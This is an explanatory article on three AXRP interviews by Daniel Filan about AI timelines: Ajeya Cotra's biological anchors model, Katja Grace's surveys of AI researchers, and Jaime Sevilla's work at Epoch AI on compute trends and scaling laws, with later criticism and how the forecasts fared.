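# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on AI forecasting: Ajeya Cotra, Katja Grace and Jaime Sevilla

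## The podcast, the three interviews and the terms they use

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (pronounced "axe-urp"), is a series of long interviews by the computer scientist Daniel Filan with researchers who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. Three of the interviews are about when very capable AI will arrive and how anyone could know. Filan interviewed Ajeya Cotra in May 2021, Katja Grace in July 2021 and Jaime Sevilla in October 2024. The three guests used different methods. They were also, strictly speaking, forecasting different events, so their dates are harder to compare than they look.

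Filan launched the podcast in December 2020. He says he wants to find out why a piece of research was done and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, which he defines as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By mid-2026 he had reached episode 49. Most episodes cover subjects other than forecasting, such as how to look inside neural networks or what legal rights AI systems might have.

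An episode usually starts from a paper or report by the guest. Filan goes through it with them, asks for definitions, repeats claims back in his own words and questions the assumptions that most affect the result. The Sevilla interview lasts about an hour and three quarters. Filan publishes a full transcript of each conversation. The conversations are informal and include much that would be left out of a finished report. Guests make mistakes doing arithmetic on the spot. Cotra changed numbers in her spreadsheet while Filan asked what would happen, and told him that for one set of inputs she had "basically nothing to go on". Many of the figures are rough because people round when they speak.

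### Filan's own work

In 2021 Filan was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, working in machine learning. He mentions in episode 10 that his advisor was the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He received his PhD in computer science in 2024. He also worked as a Senior Research Manager at MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research. In January 2025 he published a piece on the forum LessWrong about how MATS selects its mentors. After MATS he worked on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Daniel Filan* page still listed him as a member of technical staff in February 2026. By June METR listed him as former staff, without naming a new employer.

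No published AI timeline of Filan's own turned up.

### The three interviews

Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that supports work on AI risk among other causes. She and Filan discussed her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. AXRP (2021) published the interview on 28 May as a transcript only, noting that a problem with the recording ruled out an audio release. Cotra uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI model, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much.

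Grace ran AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the long-term effects of AI. The interview covers *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 paper by Grace and four co-authors, and AI Impacts' research on other technologies, including chess programs and the cotton gin. She asks experts what they expect, and checks arguments about sudden AI progress against the history of other technologies.

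Sevilla was the director of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable machine-learning models and the resources used to make them. In episode 37, Filan interviewed him about Epoch's work on computing power, training data and improvements in algorithms. Epoch measures how fast those inputs grow, extends the trends, and looks for anything that might change them. Sevilla contrasted this approach with that of AI Impacts, which in his view relies more on surveys and on analogies with other technologies.

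The three bodies of work overlap. One of Cotra's two sources on algorithmic progress was an older report by Grace, and Cotra treated Grace's survey as a useful second perspective on her own answer. Three years later, Sevilla used Cotra's estimate of the computation in evolution as a rough upper limit. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

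Filan has since returned to the subject. In episode 47, Filan (2026) interviewed David Rein of METR about time horizons, which measure AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. AXRP (2026) introduced the episode with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means roughly that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The "effective horizon length" in Cotra's interview is a different quantity, which measures how long a model must act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Episode 34, with Beth Barnes, is on AI evaluations.

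AXRP also has a short interview from February 2025 with Anthony Aguirre, who started the forecasting site Metaculus partly to serve the Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk organisation he co-founded. Aguirre told Filan that the forecasts had been surprisingly little use to the institute. He said that whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision, but that the work of defining the event precisely is very valuable. He made an exception for the arrival of AGI, because he thought moving the forecast from 2035 to 2030 did affect what people in AI safety worked on.

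### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. FLOP measures how much computation is done, and FLOP per second measures how fast. The spoken forms are easy to confuse. Cotra uses "petaflops" for 10^15 FLOP per second, while Filan, in the Sevilla interview, uses "FLOPs" for a total number of operations.

The human brain illustrates the difference between computing speed and total computation. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty years contain roughly 10^9 seconds, so a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in total by age 30.

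A computer's speed alone is a poor guide to when AI will match people. Sevilla says that a single H100, the graphics chip that many AI companies were buying at the time, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, which is also Cotra's figure for the brain. Forecasters in the 1990s, including Ray Kurzweil, expected human-level AI around when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. Cotra told Filan that they had underestimated what it would take to find a program that makes such a computer behave intelligently.

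In modern machine learning, developers find that program through training. A model starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers repeatedly feed it data, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation it uses each time is counted separately.

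The totals are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of two orders of magnitude. This also makes growth rates easier to compare. Sevilla told Filan that training compute was growing fourfold each year while hardware improved by 35%, and that compute was therefore growing about five times as fast. Filan thought the ratio should be twelve. Sevilla was counting in orders of magnitude. A fourfold increase is about 0.6 of an order of magnitude and a 35% increase is about 0.12, so the ratio is five. At that rate, hardware takes nearly five years to improve by the factor that training compute grows in one.

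### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how large a model's error will be from its size and the amount of data in its training. For a language model, the error (researchers call it the loss) measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Those pieces are tokens, and one token is about 80% of a word on average. Filan read a typical scaling law aloud to Sevilla in words. In symbols it is:

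error = E + A/(parameters^a) + B/(tokens^b)

E is the irreducible error, which scaling cannot remove because even a perfect model could not fully predict human writing. The second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. The constants A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. If a were 0.5, quadrupling the number of parameters would halve the penalty for model size. The exponents that researchers find for language models tend to be smaller than that, so halving either penalty usually takes more than four times as many parameters or as much data.

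The two penalties are separate, and a developer who enlarges the model without finding more text will eventually get almost nothing for it, since the data term stays where it was. Both have to grow, and both cost computation. Sevilla gave the usual rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12), or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Cotra's total for thirty years of a human brain's computation. If a developer increases both the number of parameters and the amount of training text tenfold, the computation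 required rises a hundredfold.

Filan said he had thought of scaling laws as something like facts of nature. Sevilla told him that they are more contingent. Each one holds for a particular model design and way of training, and dozens of papers on different set-ups give slightly different formulas. A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the formulas predict a model's error, while people want to know when AI will be able to do their jobs or run a laboratory. When Filan asked how to translate error into abilities like these, Sevilla said he did not have a good answer. Every forecast based on computation needs some way to get from FLOP to ability, and Cotra's comparison with the brain is an attempt to provide one.

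### A median is one point on a curve

Forecasters in this field usually spread probability over many years and quote the median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Cotra gave Filan a median of about 2050, rounded from her model's output of 2053. The same model gave a 3% chance within five years, 20% by 2036 and roughly 80% by 2100. The remaining probability, roughly 20%, covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens.

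Two forecasts with the same median can differ widely on the chance that transformative AI arrives soon. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for her employer, Open Philanthropy, was whether the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, because that would justify spending more on AI risk, and spending it on today's researchers and companies. A forecast with a median of 2050 and a 20% chance by 2036 meets that threshold. Somebody who was sure that the technology would arrive between 2045 and 2055 could also give a median of 2050, but would fall below the threshold and see no urgency in 2021.

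### Three different targets

Cotra forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. She measures this as economic growth about ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Filan asked whether this definition was concrete enough, since it included so little detail about the software itself. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, but she wanted to avoid arguments about whether the change would come from one program or many, or whether a machine can love. Her calculation uses a narrower proxy, the date when somebody could afford to train a single model that would bring about the change if people put copies of it to work everywhere.

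The researchers in Grace's survey estimated when *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, would arrive. HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone has put them to work.

In the Sevilla interview, Filan asks about *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, and defines it as AI that can take over scientific and technological progress from humans. Cotra had used the term differently in 2021, for a program that can do everything a human can do, equally well.

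Suppose a company builds a system that designs experiments, runs them in automated laboratories and makes discoveries faster than any human team, but cannot repair a roof. By Filan's definition this is AGI. It is not HLMI, because people still do at least one task better or more cheaply. Whether it is transformative depends on how quickly the rest of the world uses its discoveries. If factories, regulators and builders need decades, the economy may go on doubling every 25 years for some time. A collection of specialised programs, none of them any good at science, could be transformative without being AGI if it automated enough ordinary work to speed up growth tenfold.

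HLMI cannot arrive before AGI in Filan's sense, because research is itself a task. Transformative AI could come before or after either.

The difference in terms matters when comparing the forecasts. Cotra told Filan that Grace's survey was "broadly in line" with her own model, and recalled the survey's median as 2050 or 2060. But she also said that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall than a human, while HLMI has to beat human workers at everything. By her account, then, transformative AI is easier to achieve, and one would expect it sooner. If the two medians are nearly the same, the survey's respondents were probably more optimistic than Cotra about the pace of AI, or they did not read the definition very strictly. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The respondents put HLMI 45 years away but the automation of all occupations about 120 years away,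 though Grace thought the two should be much the same.

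## Ajeya Cotra on biological anchors, May 2021

The harder half of Cotra's forecast is estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Her answers span about 22 orders of magnitude. She separately works out when somebody could afford that much computation.

### From the brain to a model

A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each fires about once a second. Cotra told Filan that her central estimate counts each firing as one to ten FLOP, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons may also do something complicated internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. The estimate comes from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. People who think it is too low usually argue that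 an organ as impressive as the brain must be doing more computation somewhere. Carlsmith looked at where that extra computation might happen and thought most of the possibilities were implausible. Cotra considers the estimate the most important number in the model, because every anchor depends on it.

A transformative model need not match a person at everything, so Cotra divides her brain estimate by ten. She then multiplies by roughly a hundred, because engineers tend to do worse than evolution. Cameras have fewer megapixels than eyes and cost more to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to make. This gives a model ten times as large as the brain, doing 10^16 FLOP for each second of thought at human speed.

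*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) converts that speed into a number of parameters. Typical neural networks, run at human speed, would do between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A value of about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

### Six anchors

The six anchors are different ways of estimating the computation that training would take. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of the report.

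| Anchor | What Cotra counts | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale model, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 FLOP | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | |
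| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by about age 30. Cotra raises this about a thousandfold because machines learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still less useful than a person at almost any job. Cotra then raises the median again to correct for what markets would already have noticed.

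For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 of them alive at any time, over about 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors. Training would search, much more efficiently than evolution did, for something as compact as a genome that would then grow into a good learner. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because nobody builds models that way and the nearest attempts she found had not worked well.

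### Why the horizon matters so much

For the neural network anchors, Cotra uses a formula with three factors:

training compute = FLOP per second × horizon in seconds × number of data points

number of data points = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

With 3 × 10^14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each takes one second, training costs 10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14, or roughly 10^31 FLOP. If each takes a year, the total is about 2 × 10^38. The brain estimate, the size of the model and the number of examples are the same in both cases. (Cotra uses ranges for her inputs, so her medians do not match this arithmetic exactly.)

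What counts as one data point depends on how often the learner gets feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game to learn whether it won. A student who works on a hard problem for an hour before looking up the answer gets one data point an hour. In evolution, an animal gets one per lifetime, when it reproduces or fails to.

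Filan suggested that the horizon was closely related to noise in the training signal, but Cotra said they were different. If an image classifier gets feedback on only half its answers, the developer can show it more images, all at once. The result of making a cup of coffee is clear, but the steps have to happen in order before anyone can judge it. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but less willing to assume the same about horizons, which were getting longer. Game-playing programs looked about 7 seconds ahead in 2015 and 5 to 10 minutes ahead in 2020.

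Cotra argues for long horizons in the report mainly on the grounds that a transformative model would probably have to learn new jobs as quickly as people do. Standard training methods are nowhere near that efficient, so the model would have to acquire that ability during training. Evolution gave it to animals over generations lasting months or years, so it might take that long to tell which of two models learns better.

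She also gives reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward good intermediate steps, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth, and a developer can build a long chain of reasoning out of short pieces. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes and beat human players, though a game lasts about twenty minutes. In 2020 she thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible.

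### When somebody could pay for it

Three trends make the training run affordable. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run starts at about $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In the interview, Cotra said that spending doubles every 2.5 years.

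A simplified version of the model shows why its answer falls near the middle of the century. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, $1 billion buys 10^26 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, or 300 million times as much. If each of the three trends doubles what a developer can do every 2.5 years, the gap shrinks eightfold in that time and closes in about 23 years. Counting from 2025, that gives 2048, five years earlier than the full model's 2053.

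Some of the probabilities had changed since the report. During the interview, the spreadsheet gave a 20% probability by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the original figure as about 15%.

### Filan's challenges

Filan asked why anyone would forecast AI from biology when they could extrapolate from AI's own record. Cotra replied that nobody agrees on which measure of progress to extrapolate, whereas computation can at least be measured. She had heard people argue that AI was a thousand years away because it had automated only 0.1% of jobs. She had also heard that vision, hearing, movement and language were solved, and that combining them would take only a couple of years. Somebody else might expect AI to progress from bee to fish to bird.

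Filan replied that if AI's own record is that ambiguous, a forecast from biology might just be false precision. Cotra said her personal range was a bit wider than the model's, but more like ten to eighty years than one to a thousand. Her argument is strongest against people who are confident in one of the extremes. It doesn't show that the middle of the range is in the right place, since the middle depends on the weights and trends she chose.

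Filan also asked how long training would take. A computer doing 10^20 FLOP per second needs 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to do 10^30 FLOP. Cotra answered that much of the work can run in parallel. With 100 million examples, a developer can often process 100,000 at a time and take only 1,000 steps in sequence. This doesn't reduce the total computation, but it lets the developer use more machines. A thousand times as much hardware would finish in about four months, though the cost stays the same only if somebody else rents the machines afterwards. Cotra was less sure that this would work for evolution or the longest horizons, where a single example takes years of simulated experience. She thought this might push some of the later dates back further.

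In the model, hardware and algorithms both improve along logistic curves, rising exponentially and then levelling off. Filan pointed out that data from the steep part contain very little information about where the curve will bend. Cotra more or less agreed. Computing had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, so she guessed six more over the next 80, and she made up the limits for algorithms. She argued that the limits mostly take effect after 2060 and barely affect the earlier probabilities.

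The model accounts for breakthroughs through a 10% chance that no anchor's compute is enough, which falls to 3% by 2100. In the model, breakthroughs don't make a path that needs little compute, such as the lifetime anchor, more likely over time. Cotra thought this might make her estimate too late.

Filan asked whether someone building the same model in 2050 would count algorithmic progress twice. The brain estimate would be the same then, so the forecaster might start from the same requirement and apply decades of future progress to it, although much of that progress would already have happened. Cotra admitted that the method is "kind of timeless" and that most of it would have been possible in 1950. She had tried to correct for this by comparing nature with the technology of the day, and by making the distribution wide enough that ten years' progress either way would change little. But 2050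 was almost thirty years away, and at her rates thirty years of better algorithms would cut the requirement by a factor of about 4,000.

### Changes to the spreadsheet

Cotra tried several of Filan's suggestions while they talked. Raising initial spending from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every 2.5 years raised the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%. Removing algorithmic progress cut the chance by 2036 to about 12%, and the chance by 2100 from about 80% to 60%. Keeping the chance that no anchor works at 10% mattered only late in the century, lowering the chance of transformative AI by 2100 to 70%.

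They tested a scenario with no algorithmic progress, but not one with faster progress. Cotra told Filan that she knew less about algorithmic progress than about hardware or spending. Her two sources were an OpenAI study, in which the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved about every 16 months, and the older report by Grace. She assumed slower progress than the OpenAI study had found, because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved.

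### The weights and the premise

Most of the criticism Cotra received was about the weights. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would work, and others thought nothing would work with less computation than evolution used. She had tried equal weights and found the result "pretty similar". Filan asked whether that was also true of the early years, which she had said mattered most to her employer. She conceded that the chances within five and ten years were quite different.

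Cotra's estimates for those early years also depend on how much she lowers the probability of cheap paths. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost a million dollars, somebody would already have built one. She therefore gives almost no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and gradually shrinks the reduction until it disappears at 10^27 FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. People who expected AI within five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she told Filan that to some extent she was. She estimated that if she had less faith in markets and in gradual progress, her dates would be at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

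The market argument is weaker than it looks, because it holds only if companies would have recognised a cheap path, and nobody knows which training run would work.

Cotra's weights depend on a more basic assumption, that some amount of computation within the range of the anchors would be enough for researchers who received it today to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gives that assumption a 10% chance can't get a probability above 10% from the model for any year. Lin disputes the assumption in *Biological anchors external review*, arguing that researchers don't know how to describe a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, the amount of computation evolution used is not a safe upper limit on the amount needed.

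### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Such estimates had a poor record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010 and later moved the date to 2040. Yudkowsky saw little reason to think that the computation in a brain is a guide to what a very different machine needs. He also expected new paradigms that no smooth curve for algorithms could represent. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), observed that these two arguments mostly add uncertainty. But Yudkowsky also argued that the forecast was too late, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

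Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific complaints. The title of his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, states its thesis. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force route, so if somebody will be able to afford it by a certain date, a cleverer route can only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

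This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's point about direction, since a bound can be later than the actual date and still be correct. It doesn't answer Lin's objection that the bound may not hold. Cotra also didn't use the model only as a bound. In her 2022 update, she wrote that its results had been close to her overall view when she published it.

### What happened to the forecast

In May 2021 the report was still a draft. Cotra was tired of working on it, and people she respected worried that an official-looking version might spread on Twitter and encourage investment in AI. She told Filan she wasn't fully convinced by this worry, but the draft still included a request not to post its key graphs on social media.

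By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while later measurements suggest 200%, or a threefold improvement. The OpenAI study had used an old image-recognition task on which the easy gains were gone, and progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

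Changing only that number in the simplified calculation above closes the gap in about 12 years instead of 23, which moves the date from 2048 to 2037. In 2025, John Crox made a fuller correction to a successor to Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson's model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Using Epoch's measurements, Crox got 2030.

The model's structure made this mistake harder to see. Cotra had told Filan that only the training requirement was a full probability distribution. Hardware, spending and algorithms each had a single forecast per year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2022 that this would make the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

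The LessWrong post *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disputes that one bad input explains the miss. It argues that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model in her sense, so neither side can check the requirement directly. A reader's comment on the retrospective, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, suggests that social pressure may have fixed the answer in advance, and that a faster rate of algorithmic progress would have led to an offsetting change elsewhere. The interview offers a little support for this. Open Philanthropy had suspected since 2016 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, and the report confirmed it. But Cotra also published a spreadsheet in which anyone could change the inputs, which someone protecting a conclusion would be unlikely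 to do.

Forecasters still add up computation and better algorithms, but some no longer use biology to estimate how much is required. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises a model that originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons.

Cotra now works at METR and forecasts nearer events. Her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of about $17 billion a year, but they reached $30.5 billion. In a January 2026 post, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She also expected the longest METR time horizon to reach 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (margin of error 5 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised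 her time-horizon guess to more than 100 hours. She kept the 10% chance, but thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years. Neither post gives a new median for transformative AI.

### The puzzle game

Filan asked what could change her mind about the weights within five years. Cotra described a puzzle game something like *Baba Is You*, whose levels take a good player an hour and give no score or other feedback until the end. If a model learned it with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move weight towards the short-horizon anchor. In a related estimate, the report says that training a fairly small model to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, with a one-hour horizon, would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million.

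Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on long programming and mathematics problems. Their models now complete tasks that take people many hours. Astral Codex Ten rules out the "seconds" anchor because AI can already do tasks of that length without being AGI, but this confuses the length of a task with the delay before feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word but can work for hours is some evidence for short horizons. Cotra had listed this kind of generalisation as a reason why short horizons might be enough.

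It is still not the experiment she described. The models learned an enormous amount from text before they attempted any long task, and programming provides plenty of feedback along the way, such as error messages and tests. A comparison with her formula would require knowing how much computation went into learning the long tasks and how often the model received a reward. Cotra's game forecasts for 2026 don't settle the question either, because they are about how well a model plays, while her test was about how much computation it takes to learn. She thought AI would probably play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, but would not match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2*.

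## Katja Grace on expert surveys and the history of technology, July 2021

Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers, whereas Cotra chose most of her model's inputs herself. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts also break large questions, such as whether AI will advance in a jump, into smaller ones that can be answered with data. They studied cotton gins as part of this work.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so that people with strong opinions about AI would be no more likely than others to take part. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

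Respondents gave three points for each forecast, such as the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45. Other respondents forecast the automation of all occupations, and their average reached 50% after 122 years.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Grace told Filan that it was unusual for a field to believe this about its own project. Filan pointed out that respondents also gave a high chance of an extremely good outcome (the median was 20%), and that it was unclear whether the two balanced. Grace agreed, but thought the high stakes were a reason to try to steer the result.

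### Equivalent questions with different answers

In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan asked what explained the survey's large inconsistencies. Grace mostly didn't know, but she wanted to emphasize them more than the headline date.

The biggest gap is between tasks and occupations, although every job consists of tasks. Odder still, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers' jobs in 109, although AI research is one of the tasks HLMI would have to do. The survey assigned questions at random, so the questions probably account for most of the gap. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before answering about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though the question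 was about feasibility.

People asked to name a year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving also gave dates about a decade earlier than those implied by the answers of people asked for its probability by a given year. The two questions should produce consistent answers, since somebody who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 can say so in response to either. Grace had seen the same effect in a trial with online workers, and it appeared across the survey's narrow tasks too. She guessed that people like to give low probabilities and feel strange answering "the year 3000".

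Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Filan found the regional gap puzzling, since many researchers study on one continent and work on another. Grace suspected that people rely more on culture when they have little contact with what they are estimating. Her guess fits the figures for truck driving, a much nearer prospect, for which the two groups' medians were 10.2 and 10.6 years.

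### What the answers are worth

Filan asked whether researchers are usually calibrated about their own field, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Grace guessed not. She records her own predictions in a spreadsheet and does worse on those about her work, which are often about whether she will finish something by the end of the week.

Grace said that the gaps should undermine confidence in the results "quite a lot", but that noisy answers can still be good evidence when averaged over enough framings. Filan suggested that the results may show only that HLMI isn't impossible. Grace thought they might show a little more, because even if researchers have no idea how many decades away a distant technology is, more of them would probably notice if it were five years away.

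Averaging across framings reduces errors that point in different directions, but not an error that every framing shares. Nobody knows whether asking for years or probabilities gives the better answer, so the 45-year figure gives the two equal weight.

Grace preferred to ask experts about things they know directly and work out the rest from their answers. The survey's third set of questions did this, based on an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose a researcher joined a subfield six years ago and thinks it has since closed 20% of the gap to human performance. At that rate, the remaining 80% will take another 24 years. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points came in the last three years, the current rate is 5 points a year, and the rest will take only 16 years.

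Acceleration makes the method inaccurate in this way, and 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. The simple extrapolation still gives a rough upper limit on the time remaining if progress doesn't slow down. In Hanson's earlier, informal survey, it gave dates hundreds of years away. In Grace's, it came out fairly close to the direct HLMI forecast, except among people who had been in their field a long time, whose answers again implied centuries. Filan thought acceleration could explain this, since newcomers had seen only the fast years. Grace hadn't checked whether the numbers fitted this explanation, and suggested that a first year in an exciting field may simply feel productive.

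### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, covered six publication venues instead of two and had a 15% response rate. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare all three rounds. (Their date for automating all occupations in the 2016 round differs slightly from the original.)

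| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The framing effects persisted in 2023. Respondents asked for a year put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Forecasts for tasks and occupations were still about 70 years apart. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, but this isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap in 2016, which compared them only with North Americans. The third method gave 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question.

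The change between rounds is better evidence than any single date, because the questions stayed almost the same and a constant bias cancels out. The HLMI forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years, to 2047, in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released. The wider choice of venues doesn't seem to explain this, since researchers from the original two venues held similar views to the rest. The shift may be the kind of noticing that Grace had told Filan to expect, though 2047 was still a long way off. Forecasts for narrow tasks, which are closer to researchers' daily work, moved much less, by one year on average.

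The dates also depend on how the analyst fits and combines the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement.

Some of the narrow forecasts were far too late. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI helped prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

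The median chance of an outcome like extinction was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace answers that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. That is a good reply about who took part, but it doesn't show that people mean 5% when they write it. In a related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower when they saw examples of unlikely events. Grace and her co-authors accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though training in quantitative work may reduce it.

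Grace ran another round in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. No published results turned up.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. The median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed at 80%. If that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their date for even odds is later than that. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, yet these experts were no more optimistic than the researchers surveyed in 2023.

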